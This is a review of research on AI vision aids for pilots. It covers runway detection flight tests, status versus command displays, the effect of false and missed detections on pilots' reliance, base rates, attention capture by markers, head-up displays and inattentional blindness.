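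The team's planned confirmation prompt might have resolved this, depending on its wording. When only 12R is in view, a pilot asked "Is this a runway?" should answer yes, but a pilot asked "Is this 12L?" has to realise that a second runway is about to appear beside the first. It would help to show the airport's layout next to the camera picture, and the database already has the coordinates of both runways. The software could also wait to ask until both were in view, although this would leave the pilot less time.

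Balduzzi and colleagues write in their main text that the software withheld guidance on two approaches. In the appendix, they report two approaches on which it established a track outside the runway and gave erroneous guidance. It is hard to tell whether these are the same two approaches, because the flight records also differ. The main text lists nine approaches on the first flight and eleven on the second, while the appendix lists eleven and nine, including the final landings. The team had not finished the part of the software that detects unsuitable pictures, and flew with it switched off. They write that the newer version easily recognises the situation and withholds guidance.

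Those two approaches would have been a good test of the overlay. If the blue lines lay beside the runway, anyone comparing them with the picture should have seen that the guidance was wrong, even though the needle alone might have looked normal. The appendix shows the recorded data but not whether anyone on board noticed.

The system falsely detected the river with two bridges as a runway while the aircraft was cruising between airports. The team attributes the false detections mostly to a lack of training data and to its choice to accept more of them in order to miss fewer runways. That choice makes sense if pilots reliably reject the extra boxes, but the team did not measure this in the flights.

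The system is meant to be used only when the sun is at least 5 degrees above the horizon. The evening flight, on which the software missed a runway that FAA pilots could see, went beyond this limit. On most of the approaches made during and after sunset, the software did better than this limit would suggest. Guidance began about 1.4 miles out on the first evening approach to Sebastian, and that distance gradually shrank as the light faded. At 70 knots, an aircraft that receives guidance at 1 mile has about 36 seconds before it reaches the system's limit of 0.3 miles, less than half the time it would have from 2 miles.

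In good light, the system can detect a runway from farther away, which gives the pilot more time to select it. In a press release published by AVweb, *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), Daedalean's chief executive said that from almost 5 kilometres away, the system detected a runway that was not in its training data. At 70 knots, that would leave the pilot about 36 seconds to select the runway before guidance could begin at 2 nautical miles. This is the company's best case, and a faster aircraft would have less time.

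The flights tested the software and not the interface. Balduzzi and colleagues put symbology and human-machine interaction outside the scope of the project. The prototype used GPS to help select the runway before each landing, and the confirmation prompt did not yet exist. The team asked the FAA observers to note whether the overlays were correct, whether they jittered and whether the system raised any human-factors concerns. This was a reasonable way to look for obvious problems, but the observers knew they were there to judge the overlays and could give the tablet their full attention, which a pilot landing the aircraft could not. Nobody measured how long it took to choose a runway or how many wrong candidates a pilot accepted.

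### Where these systems stand in 2026

Airbus presented its Vision Landing Application at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris in June 2026. Cameras on the aircraft film the runway, and software uses the runway's features to work out the aircraft's position. According to Military Aerospace's *Airbus demonstrates AI-powered Vision Landing Application for future flight operations*, the system gives crews and aircraft systems an additional source of position data, and the long-term aim is automatic landing at airports without advanced ground equipment. The Spanish technology site Xataka reports that the work is still research and that the demonstration explained the technology but did not include a landing. According to Xataka, the two main uses are landing at remote airfields and in places where satellite navigation is unreliable.

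The application builds on several earlier Airbus projects. The first, ATTOL, began in 2018 and showed that an aircraft could taxi, take off and land using image recognition. In DragonFly, Airbus explored ways for automation to assist the crew, and in Auto'Mate it applied cameras, laser sensors and precise positioning to refuelling in flight. Airbus also has a test vehicle, Optimate, which Xataka describes as a kind of A350 cockpit on wheels. Engineers can use it to try sensors and automation at a real airport without flying.

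The published accounts of the Vision Landing Application do not describe what the crew would see, though that greatly affects how well a pilot can check the system. If the software draws an outline on a camera picture, the pilot can compare the outline with the runway. If it only passes a position to the navigation computer, the crew may see a slightly different number on a familiar display, with nothing to show that it came from a camera or which runway the camera was following.

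Other developers have moved directly to automating the landing. AINonline (2019) reported that the C2Land project tested vision-assisted automatic landing on a Diamond DA42, a light twin-engine aircraft. Martin Kügler, a project researcher at the Technical University of Munich, expected demand to come from automated cargo aircraft and air taxis. A pilot in such an aircraft would mainly need to know whether to let the landing continue, and might never select a runway from a picture.

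Daedalean's main product for pilots, PilotEye, detects other aircraft, not runways. In a white paper, Daedalean (2022) announced that PilotEye would launch with Avidyne in 2023 and said that FAA certification was in progress. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, covers three companies' AI products for general aviation and describes PilotEye as a way to avoid collisions by detecting hazards with cameras. Avionics News (2023) reported that Honeywell, a much larger avionics company, had agreed to work with Daedalean on automatic take-off and landing, and that Honeywell's investment arm had bought a stake in Daedalean on undisclosed terms.

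The landing system had a less definite route to market. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (2021) published the company's description of it as an aid for aeroplane and helicopter pilots and a step towards full autonomy. The 2022 white paper gives the clearest public account of what pilots would see. Daedalean wrote that the certified screens already in cockpits lacked the size, resolution and, above all, processing power to show video properly. It therefore proposed showing a thumbnail of the runway on an existing screen and fuller pictures on an uncertified tablet.

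A thumbnail would be enough for the pilot to reject a river, but much less useful for checking a pose. From 1.5 nautical miles, a runway 23 metres wide looks about as wide as the full moon. The team's argument applies only if the blue lines follow the runway's edges closely, and on a small picture, lines that are several per cent out could easily look correct. The pilot would therefore need a large, sharp image, and under this plan would have had one only on the uncertified tablet.

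The same plan would turn landing guidance into steering cues on the flight director, so the pilot would choose the runway on a status display and fly to it using a command display. For a later product, Daedalean imagined an electronic co-pilot that communicates mainly by voice, presents only the hazards relevant at that moment, and proposes manoeuvres along with the data behind them. Daedalean wanted to avoid filling the cockpit with instruments that compete for the pilot's attention, but under this design the software would also decide how much of the evidence the pilot sees.

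## Do pilots decide better when shown evidence or when told what to do?

Researchers have compared status displays with command displays since at least 1990, though in tasks other than landing. In the best-known experiments, both displays help when the aid is right and do harm when it is wrong, but wrong commands do more harm than wrong status information. The evidence that correct commands save time is weaker than one might expect.

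In 1990 Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task and decide whether to engage them. A decision aid showed some participants its identification of the aircraft, others a recommendation to engage or hold fire, and others both. When the aid was right, the identification and the recommendation helped about equally. When it was wrong, participants who had seen only the identification suffered least. A likely reason is that someone who reads "hostile" still has to decide whether to engage, and may look at other information while deciding.

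### Ice on the wing or ice on the tail

The early experiment most similar to landing is Sarter and Schroeder's on icing, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. They randomly divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one was shown where on the aircraft ice had formed, and one was shown what to do about it. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing the aid, also describe the experiment and give some of its figures.

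The location of the ice matters because ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. When an iced wing stalls, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. When an iced tailplane stalls, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back and retract the flaps. A pilot who misdiagnoses the stall will tend to make it worse.

Pilots without an aid stalled 30 per cent of the time. Those given accurate information stalled 18 per cent of the time, and those given inaccurate information 89 per cent. These figures combine the two displays, so they do not show how much results differed between them. But Sarter and Schroeder report that inaccurate information was particularly harmful both on the command display and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing.

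Since the aid was wrong 30 per cent of the time, these rates imply that pilots with the aid stalled on about 39 per cent of approaches overall, more often than pilots without it. By the same arithmetic, the aid would have had to be right about 83 per cent of the time for the two groups to stall equally often. The calculation is rough, because it assumes that the approaches on which the aid was wrong were no harder than the others, and four of the 20 approaches had no ice to cause a stall. Even so, the aid seems to have left these pilots worse off.

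When the status display was inaccurate, the pilots using it also did worse than the pilots with no aid. "Ice on the tail" is a conclusion, and a pilot who believes it will probably pull back, much as he would if a display told him to. The pilots in the simulator could check it only against the buffeting they felt in the airframe or the controls and what they knew about icing.

Many pilots may not know enough for that. The icing project also surveyed regional airline pilots, sending out 6,407 questionnaires and analysing 386 replies. Of those who replied, 93 per cent said they detected and diagnosed ice mainly by visual checks, although a pilot cannot always see the tail. The replies also showed gaps and misconceptions in pilots' knowledge of icing.

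Sarter and Schroeder conclude from the experiment that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, draw on the same experiment but allow an exception for urgent problems such as a stall, where a command may be better even if it is sometimes wrong. They favour a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when the pilot has more time. These conditions conflict when an aircraft stalls close to the ground, because the pilot has to respond at once and the wrong response could kill everyone on board.

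### Speed, and what happens as automation does more

In a 2007 experiment, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman measured speed as well as accuracy. Eighteen participants used a decision aid to choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy in a military targeting task. One version of the aid only organised the relevant information. Three others also gave advice, ranging from a ranked list of every option to a single best choice. The researchers set the aid to be right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

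Participants decided faster with a correct aid than with none. When the more reliable aid was wrong, every version that gave advice led to worse decisions than the version that only organised information. When the less reliable aid was wrong, both kinds of version hurt performance. One explanation is that people check advice less when it is usually right. If so, the extra harm from each wrong command may grow as aids improve, although wrong commands will also become rarer.

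The time saving was relative to having no aid, but a designer choosing between a status display and a command display needs to compare the two directly. In principle a command should be quicker, because it spares the pilot the step from diagnosis to action, but only if the pilot follows it without first reconstructing the diagnosis. A pilot who skips the diagnosis also gives up the chance to catch a mistake.

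Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis of how people perform as automation takes over more of the work, from gathering information to carrying out actions. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and their workload fell somewhat, but they performed worse when the automation failed and were less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, as a cockpit system would if it went from drawing a box around a runway to saying "descend".

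Jamieson and Skraaning later looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear-plant simulator and did not find it. Professionals may bring knowledge that laboratory volunteers lack, and they usually have other instruments to consult. But these advantages don't fully protect them. The participants in the icing experiment were commercial pilots, and wrong information still badly hurt their performance. The harm was particularly large in the icing conditions they were unfamiliar with, which fits the idea that knowledge protects people from a bad aid.

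### Choosing an airport in an emergency

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied a slower decision: where to land when a flight cannot reach its destination. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, nearly all of them first officers, with a median of 2,500 flying hours. Each pilot sat alone at a simulated Airbus A320. A tablet beside the simulator listed the surrounding airports in a table, with their runways and weather, the flying time to each and the fuel that would be left on arrival. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

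- **Baseline.** The table appeared only after an emergency and had no marks on it.
- **Recommendations.** The table appeared only after an emergency. The software sorted the airports by its own score, recommended up to three and marked problems in yellow or red. Pilots could edit the criteria.
- **Continuous support.** The table was available throughout the flight, with possible problems such as a wet runway in yellow or red. After an emergency the marks changed to suit it, but the software never recommended an airport.
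- **Both.** Pilots had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations after an emergency.

The score came from a hand-tuned formula, not a neural network, but the formula combined so many criteria that a pilot would have had trouble seeing exactly why one airport ranked first.

Every pilot faced the same three emergencies. After an engine failure on the way from Geneva to London, the software favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea north of Tenerife, the software favoured Casablanca. The researchers expected disagreement, because four pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the baseline version, so the software seems to have made little difference.

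In the last emergency, the pilots learned about an hour before landing that Hamburg had closed because of a power cut. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but it didn't account for traffic, and every other flight bound for Hamburg might be heading there too. Hanover had filled up in the real event on which the scenario was based. The researchers had told the pilots that the software considered only what was in its table. When a pilot brought up traffic, the researchers said that Hanover was running out of room. The table in this section shows how many of the eight pilots in each group chose Hanover, and how many avoided it because they had thought of the traffic.

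| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 5 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 |
| Continuous support | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that recommendations made pilots rely too much on the software. The rise from one pilot at baseline to six with recommendations is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02 on a one-sided test). But they tested each version only against the baseline, and the evidence that continuous support misleads pilots less than recommendations do is much weaker. By the same test, if the two versions were equally misleading, a gap at least as large as the one observed, six pilots against four, would occur about 30% of the time.

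The comparison with the baseline is also less clear than it looks. Two of the seven baseline pilots who avoided Hanover did so because Berlin was closer, and did not mention traffic. That leaves five baseline pilots who rejected Hanover because of traffic, compared with two in the recommendations group, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Those two were among the three pilots in their group who set the recommendations aside and thought for themselves. This fits the researchers' explanation, but the numbers are very small. An airline cockpit also has two pilots, so a colleague might have brought up traffic.

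Continuous support left the choice of airport to the pilot, so it counts as a status display, but its colours may have steered pilots towards the wrong answer. Several airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways with "medium to good" braking, which the software marked in red. Baseline pilots saw the same words without the red and either dismissed them in a short comment or did not mention them. Seven of the eight chose Berlin. Many pilots who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, even though they judged the braking acceptable, and one said the marks were why Hanover had seemed worth considering.

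The recommendations did not save time compared with continuous support. After the engine failure, pilots decided about 85 seconds sooner on average with recommendations than with the bare table, 99 seconds sooner with continuous support, and 119 seconds sooner with both. The differences among the three AI versions could easily be chance. In the medical emergency, pilots with the bare table decided about as fast as those with either recommendations or continuous support, because most pilots only checked whether the nearest airport would do. Pilots with both were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although this difference passes only a lenient statistical threshold (p = 0.073). When Hamburg closed, nobody was in a hurry, and the four groups took about the same time.

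Recommendations saved less time than one might expect because pilots had to check them. A pilot who sees the answer "Casablanca" before anything else about the problem has to work backwards to look for faults in it. Many of the pilots with both kinds of support had already chosen Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Decision time was measured from when the pilot switched to the emergency display, so it excluded the time these pilots had spent preparing. That is reasonable, since crews often have time to spare during a quiet cruise and very little in an emergency.

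Interruptions spoiled some of this preparation. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine. By then the aircraft had moved, so they had to work out again which airports were close. On the way to Hamburg, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but then needed a convenient airport near the destination.

All the pilots accepted the coloured hints in principle, though seven said the hints had to make sense to be useful. The pilots were divided on recommendations: 17 found them helpful or wanted them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. For *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had shown pilots two mock-ups of such an aid. Those pilots similarly seemed to prefer unobtrusive hints to a ranked list of airports, and they did not want to have to work out how far to trust the software during an emergency.

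These preferences are a poor guide to performance, since half the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover. In the 2024 study, 30 of the 32 pilots valued having a quick overview of information that they now have to collect from several places. The baseline version also gave them this overview, and the pilots who used it were the least likely to fall into the trap.

### From airports and ice to a boxed runway

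A pilot in visual conditions can see the runway, so a box drawn around it is easier to check than anything pilots were shown in these experiments. Pilots in the icing simulator could not see the tail, and the diversion table did not show the traffic at Hanover. The 89 per cent stall rate is therefore a poor guide to how often pilots would accept a box drawn around a river instead of the runway.

It may be more relevant to errors that the outline does not reveal, such as a wrong runway slope in the database. To catch this error, the pilot has to weigh the guidance needle against indirect evidence, such as the height shown by another instrument or the lights beside the runway. That is much like weighing "ice on the tail" against a vibration in the controls.

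The Hanover trap is closer to a box around a real runway that the pilot should not use. The runway might be closed, or it might be the left one of a pair when the controller has cleared the aircraft to land on the right. The box would fit the picture, so a pilot who checks only the fit would accept it. The red marks in the diversion table influenced pilots even though the underlying facts were beside the marks and the pilots had read them correctly. A box on a camera picture also sits beside the evidence, so it could influence pilots too. A designer could at least avoid colours that suggest approval. A green box, for example, might suggest that the runway is safe to land on, when the software has only found something that looks like a runway.

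The aids in the icing and targeting experiments were wrong between 20 and 40 per cent of the time, which no regulator would accept in a landing system. If an aid were much more reliable, it might not matter much whether it gave status information or commands. Given the stall rates in the icing experiment, an aid that was right 99 per cent of the time would reduce stalls from 30 per cent to about 19 per cent, even if every wrong report led to a stall.

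But that result depends on how badly the pilots did without help. Pilots rarely choose the wrong runway in good visibility, so a runway finder can prevent few mistakes there, and the benefit could be outweighed if pilots accept even a few false detections. Letting pilots check the evidence is therefore most valuable in easy conditions, where they need the aid least. In poor light or at an unfamiliar airfield, the aid can help more, but the pilot's check is also less reliable.

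The 80 or 90 seconds saved in the diversion study do not transfer directly to confirming a detection. Daedalean's system guides a light aircraft for only about that long, and looking at a box takes far less time than reading a table of airports. When another aircraft is on a collision course, a pilot may have only seconds, and a command could well be the better choice.

The benefit of preparing early probably carries over. If the display showed the airport's layout before the camera could see the runway, the pilot could compare each new box with a plan instead of starting from the software's proposal. As in the diversion study, an interruption could undo this benefit. If the controller changed the runway late in the approach, the pilot's plan would be for the wrong runway, and the display would have to show the new one on the layout before asking the pilot to judge a box.

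## What happens when the system marks the wrong thing or misses something?

The pilots in the icing and diversion experiments had to judge advice about things they could not see. *Pilots and Pixels* (Ellenrieder, Ellenrieder and colleagues, 2024) tested boxes drawn around other aircraft in the view from a cockpit, which is much closer to boxing a runway. The researchers put one box where there was no aircraft and left a real aircraft unboxed. With the plainer of two display designs, nearly every pilot repeated the error.

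### Counting aircraft with a faulty aid

In visual conditions, pilots are responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft, often by eye alone. To imitate this, the researchers and a group of pilots flew together in Microsoft Flight Simulator around Frankfurt-Egelsbach and Phoenix Goodyear airports and recorded the view from the cockpit of a Cessna 172. Every scene contained two or three other aircraft. The researchers added the boxes afterwards so they could decide exactly where the aid would be wrong.

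Seventy-four licensed pilots, with about 2,300 flying hours on average, took part online between July and September 2023. Each watched three scenes in random order, with a different aid for each. One aid correctly drew a box around every aircraft, another also boxed an aircraft that did not exist, and the third left out a real one. After each scene the pilots reported the aircraft they had seen and rated their workload. The researchers then told them whether the aid had made an error, and the pilots rated their trust in it.

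Thirty-nine of the pilots saw plain magenta boxes. The other 35 saw what the researchers call an explainable version, in which a strong magenta meant that the software was confident and a pale one meant that it was not. Similar displays in other fields often run from green to red, but pilots whom the researchers consulted advised against this, because cockpits reserve red and amber for alerts. Jourdan (2024), in *From Assistance to Empowerment*, reprints the study, of which she was first author under the name Ellenrieder, and gives these averages:

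| Boxes | Aid's error | Pilots with the right count | Trust (1 to 7) | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 87% | 5.78 | 4.15 |
| Plain | False detection | 8% | 4.52 | 4.17 |
| Plain | Missed detection | 8% | 2.24 | 4.18 |
| Shaded by confidence | None | 91% | 5.81 | 4.45 |
| Shaded by confidence | False detection | 66% | 5.61 | 5.21 |
| Shaded by confidence | Missed detection | 11% | 3.14 | 4.49 |

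The combination of display and error accounts for 56 per cent of the variation in correct counts, 73 per cent of the variation in trust and 12.5 per cent of the variation in workload. (The test statistics for trust and workload seem to have changed places in the paper, but these effect sizes agree with the averages.)

With plain boxes, either error cut the share of correct counts from 87 per cent to 8, and the pilots who got the count wrong made the same mistake as the aid. The false detection is the clearer evidence of over-reliance. Nobody did the task without an aid, so the unboxed aircraft may have been hard to see, and pilots might have missed it just as often on their own. But without an aid they would have had little reason to report an aircraft that did not exist, as 36 of the 39 pilots with plain boxes did.

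Pilots can check a runway detector well by looking, but looking is a poor check on a detector of distant traffic. If the system draws a runway box around a river, pilots might reject it because they can plainly see that it is not a runway. When a box surrounds what looks like empty sky, the aircraft may just be too small to make out, so a cautious pilot has good reason to believe the box.

Knowing that such aids make mistakes did not seem to help pilots much. Every pilot used two faulty aids and learned about the first one's error before using the second. Pilots with plain boxes gave only six correct answers in their 78 scenes with an error, so at least 33 of these 39 pilots repeated the second aid's mistake after learning about the first's. They may have thought of each aid as a separate product, since the researchers introduced each with its own description.

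When the system made a false detection, the share of correct counts was 58 percentage points higher with shaded boxes than with plain ones (95 per cent confidence interval 31 to 85 points). Pilots also rated their workload about one point higher on the seven-point scale with the shaded boxes. In the scenes with no error or a missed aircraft, the difference in workload could have been due to chance. The benefit of shading depends on the software being less confident when it is wrong. The researchers could arrange this by hand, but a real detector will not necessarily give its errors lower confidence scores.

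Shading could do little to help with the missed aircraft, because there was no box to shade. Three of the 39 pilots with plain boxes got the count right, as did four of the 35 with shaded boxes.

Ellenrieder and colleagues conclude that missed detections do more harm than false ones. With shaded boxes this is true of both counts and trust, but with plain boxes it is true only of trust. The trust ratings may not carry over to real flights, because pilots gave them just after the researchers had told them about the error. In flight, a pilot is unlikely to learn of an aircraft that he and the software both missed unless it comes dangerously close. But he sees every false detection, and will recognise many of them when no aircraft appears. Over months of use, false detections could therefore damage trust more than missed ones, the reverse of the experimental result.

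The pilots watched recordings and had nothing else to do. Ellenrieder and colleagues suspect that errors could have considerably worse effects in a real cockpit, where pilots also have to fly, navigate and talk to controllers.

### Why pilots learn to doubt some marks and trust others

How often a pilot encounters each kind of error depends on how good the detector is and how common the object is. Psychologists call a correct detection a hit and a false detection a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of scenes containing the object in which the software marks it. The false-alarm rate is the share of scenes without the object in which the software marks something. The base rate is the share of all scenes that contain the object.

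Take an invented detector with a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. One pilot uses it to look for traffic, which is present in 1 per cent of scenes. Another uses it on approach to look for a runway, which is present in 95 per cent. After 10,000 scenes each, their experience looks like this:

| | Looking for traffic | Looking for a runway |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the object | 100 | 9,500 |
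| Marked correctly | 95 | 9,025 |
| Missed | 5 | 475 |
| Scenes without the object | 9,900 | 500 |
| Marked falsely | 198 | 10 |
| Share of marks that are right | 32% | 99.9% |
| Share of unmarked scenes that are really empty | 99.9% | 51% |

With hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of marks that are right is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When the object is rare enough, *f*(1 − *b*) is much larger than *hb*, so most marks are wrong even if the hit rate is high.

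Two out of three traffic marks are false, so the first pilot will learn to doubt them. The second pilot sees one false mark in about 900, and will learn to accept marks after a glance or without looking. Both habits are reasonable given what the pilots have seen, but they are risky. The first pilot may ignore one of the 95 real aircraft, and the second is badly prepared to notice when the box is on a taxiway.

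The bottom row of the table may matter more for safety. Only 5 of the 9,707 unmarked traffic scenes contain an aircraft, so even a pilot who distrusts the marks can come to rely on their absence and look out of the window less when the screen is clear. A missed aircraft is most dangerous to a pilot with that habit. On approach, about half of the unmarked scenes contain a runway, but this matters less because the pilot can usually see the runway in good visibility.

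For nine in ten traffic marks to be right, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent without detecting fewer aircraft. It might be easier to change where the pilot uses the detector. Near a busy airfield where one scene in five contains another aircraft, 92 per cent of the original detector's marks would be right.

The length of a "scene" also matters. If the 2 per cent applied to every picture, a camera like Daedalean's, which takes six a second, would produce a false box about every eight seconds. A tracker that requires several detections in a row removes most of these, but not the false boxes around lookalikes.

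The same arithmetic affects how to read a detector's test results. Before their experiment, Ellenrieder and colleagues trained YOLOv8, a widely used type of detector, on part of a collection of flight footage from Amazon's drone programme. It found 77 per cent of the aeroplanes, and 96 per cent of its aeroplane detections were right. In a sky with less traffic, it should still find about 77 per cent of the aeroplanes if they looked much the same, but fewer than 96 per cent of its aeroplane detections would be right.

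According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), a paper on cockpit traffic alerts, designers typically set the confidence threshold low because they assume that a missed detection is worse than a false alarm. This can fail because of the cry-wolf effect, which the paper describes: after enough false alarms, people start to ignore the aid, so the extra correct detections are of little use.

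### What a marker costs everything without one

Even a correct marker can lead a pilot to miss something else, because it draws attention away from the rest of the scene. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, measured this with 16 people, half Army personnel and half civilians. Each person searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in pictures of hilly terrain on three walls of a small room. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display, a see-through screen in front of the eyes. An arrow on the display pointed towards each tank and half the mines, then turned into a frame once the object was in view. Soldiers and the remaining mines had no marker.

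On one trial in ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which never had a marker and was within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The experimenters made it stand out from the background more than the other objects and told participants that reporting it took priority.

Participants found marked mines much faster than unmarked ones, and about as accurately. They found the nuclear device on 72 per cent of trials when it lay near an unmarked soldier, but on only 53 per cent when it lay near a marked tank. The arrows caused this drop even though they were accurate.

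The usual explanation is that the marker captures attention, but part of the loss may have occurred simply because the marker shortened the search, without making people less able to see what was beside it. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object. The arrow led people quickly to the tank, which left them less time to come across the device, whereas the search for an unmarked soldier took longer and covered more ground. A pilot could miss something either way, for example by finding the boxed aircraft, feeling that the job is done and not looking for a second one.

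In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) again found that markers helped people find expected objects and drew attention away from unexpected ones. The strength of this effect depended on how reliable the markers were. If people search less when the markers are usually right, a more reliable aid would make them more likely to miss the objects it has not marked.

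More recent work has looked at wrong markers as well as unmarked objects. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 people searched a room of 48 objects for one they had just been shown, either unaided or with cues on an augmented-reality headset that were occasionally wrong. As the title suggests, a cue good enough to save people time can also be too convincing when it is wrong. NUILab, a research group that hosts the paper on its site, reports that a line guiding the user's gaze saved about 7.5 seconds when people had to search all around them for several targets. In a cockpit, that could be most of the time available to avoid a collision.

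### Head-up or head-down

An overlay on a head-up display saves the pilot from looking down, but it puts more symbols in front of the outside view. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared a helmet-mounted display with a handheld one in a search for hidden targets. When the display carried few symbols, people were better at finding marked targets with the helmet display, even if the marker's position was imprecise. The helmet display gave no advantage for unmarked targets. When the researchers added irrelevant information, people did worse with the helmet display than with the handheld one, and the gap widened as they had more data to inspect.

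The two kinds of display also differ in how strongly they hold attention. In an experiment published in 1999, markers on a handheld display distracted people from unexpected objects less than markers on a helmet-mounted display did. A screen on the instrument panel may have a similar advantage, because a pilot who looks up from it sees the outside world without boxes over it.

Head-up displays do, however, help pilots fly accurately. *Allocation of Attention with Head-Up Displays*, a report from the FAA's medical institute, lists better flight-path control among their consistent benefits. In *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, Long (1994) had 32 pilots fly instrument approaches in a high-fidelity simulator with flight symbols shown either head-up or head-down. According to Yeh and colleagues' summary of the published version, showing symbols head-up worked especially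 well when they lay over the runway and the runway was in sight. When the symbols had fixed positions, the extra clutter offset the benefit of not looking down.

These findings support using an outline that follows the runway rather than a row of figures beside it. But they concern how well pilots fly, and a display that helps pilots follow the glide path could still make them slower to see a truck on the runway. In 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price found that pilots making simulated landings with a head-up display often failed to notice another vehicle or aircraft on the runway, and did so more often than pilots using instruments lower down.

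### A truck on the runway

Even with no marker to distract them, people can miss a large, unexpected object in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, by Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues, describes a study of it with 60 non-pilots at NASA's Langley Research Center.

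After three practice runs, each participant spent about five minutes on a simplified landing at Louisville, in daylight and good visibility. A third only watched while automation flew the aircraft, another third steered while automation controlled the speed, and the rest controlled both steering and speed. About ten seconds before touchdown, an orange and white truck drove from a taxiway onto the runway. The screens then went blank, and the researchers asked whether the participant had seen anything on or above the runway. Everyone then repeated the landing, but with a small red and white aircraft flying across just above the runway instead of the truck.

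| Participant's task | Missed the truck | Missed the light aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the automation | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Steering only | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Steering and speed | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Everyone | 42 of 60 (70%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

Participants who only steered did best both times. Kennedy and colleagues think a moderate workload keeps people engaged without overloading them. They report that these participants were significantly more likely to notice the truck than those in either other group. The evidence is weaker for the comparison with participants who controlled everything. If both groups were equally likely to miss the truck, a gap at least as large as 10 misses against 15 would arise by chance about one time in five, on a two-sided exact test.

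The question about the runway after the first landing warned participants that there had been something to see. In the second landing, those who were only watching missed half as many objects and rated the task as more demanding, which suggests that they had spare attention and began to use it. Those who were flying the whole aircraft hardly improved, presumably because they had no attention to spare. However, the truck always appeared in the first landing and the light aircraft in the second, so some of the improvement may have come from the light aircraft being easier to spot.

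The 70 per cent figure does not estimate how often pilots miss a truck, because pilots train to scan the runway and know that a vehicle might stray onto it, whereas the participants had barely learned the task. The experiment does show that people can miss a visible object even when noticing it would prevent a collision. The 1980 head-up display result suggests that professional training does not remove the problem.

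Part of Kennedy and colleagues' set-up resembled a detection aid, though they did not test one. The main flight display repeated the outside view with speed, altitude, heading and a flight-path symbol drawn over it, much like a camera picture with an overlay. Most participants missed the truck even though it appeared on both screens.

A box around the runway would not have shown the pilots the truck, because it would have fitted the runway equally well whether or not the truck was there. A system could also mark vehicles, but they would very rarely be on the runway. If a vehicle strayed onto it in one landing out of 10,000, the hypothetical detector described earlier would be right about once in every 200 marks. A vehicle detector would need a far lower false-alarm rate than a runway detector before pilots had good reason to abandon a landing based on its marks alone.

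### What designers can change

The pilot has to see the object to judge it, so a marker should not cover what it marks. In the 1998 experiment, participants had to tell friendly tanks and soldiers from enemy ones by the direction they faced. They were more accurate with symbols in a fixed position than with symbols that lay on the terrain. Yeh and colleagues had expected that a frame over a tank might hide which way it faced. The results are indirect evidence of this, because they combine the tanks with soldiers, which had no frame. On a runway, thick lines could hide the edges the pilot needs to see to check the fit. Thinner lines would help, as would a button that briefly hides the overlay.

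The evidence is clearest for clutter, at least on displays in the line of sight. The 2003 result is a reason to leave out boxes the pilot does not need, such as those around parked aircraft or traffic that is already moving away. Leaving this to the pilot may not work, since Yeh and colleagues cite a warning from Dudfield, Hardiman and Selcon that busy users may have no time to add or remove symbols. If the software removes boxes instead, it will also remove the box around a real threat that it has misjudged as harmless.

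For the threshold, Ellenrieder and colleagues measured what their own detector gained and lost at each step:

| Change in confidence threshold | False detections | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 40% | Down 35% | Up 3% |
| From 40% to 60% | Down 56% | Up 5% |
| From 60% to 80% | Down 99% | Up 21% |

Together, the first two steps removed about 71 per cent of the false detections and increased missed detections by about 8 per cent. This looks like a worthwhile trade-off for a traffic aid that would otherwise give repeated false alarms. The last step removed nearly all the remaining false detections but made missed aircraft considerably more common, which is harder to justify when the pilot may also miss them.

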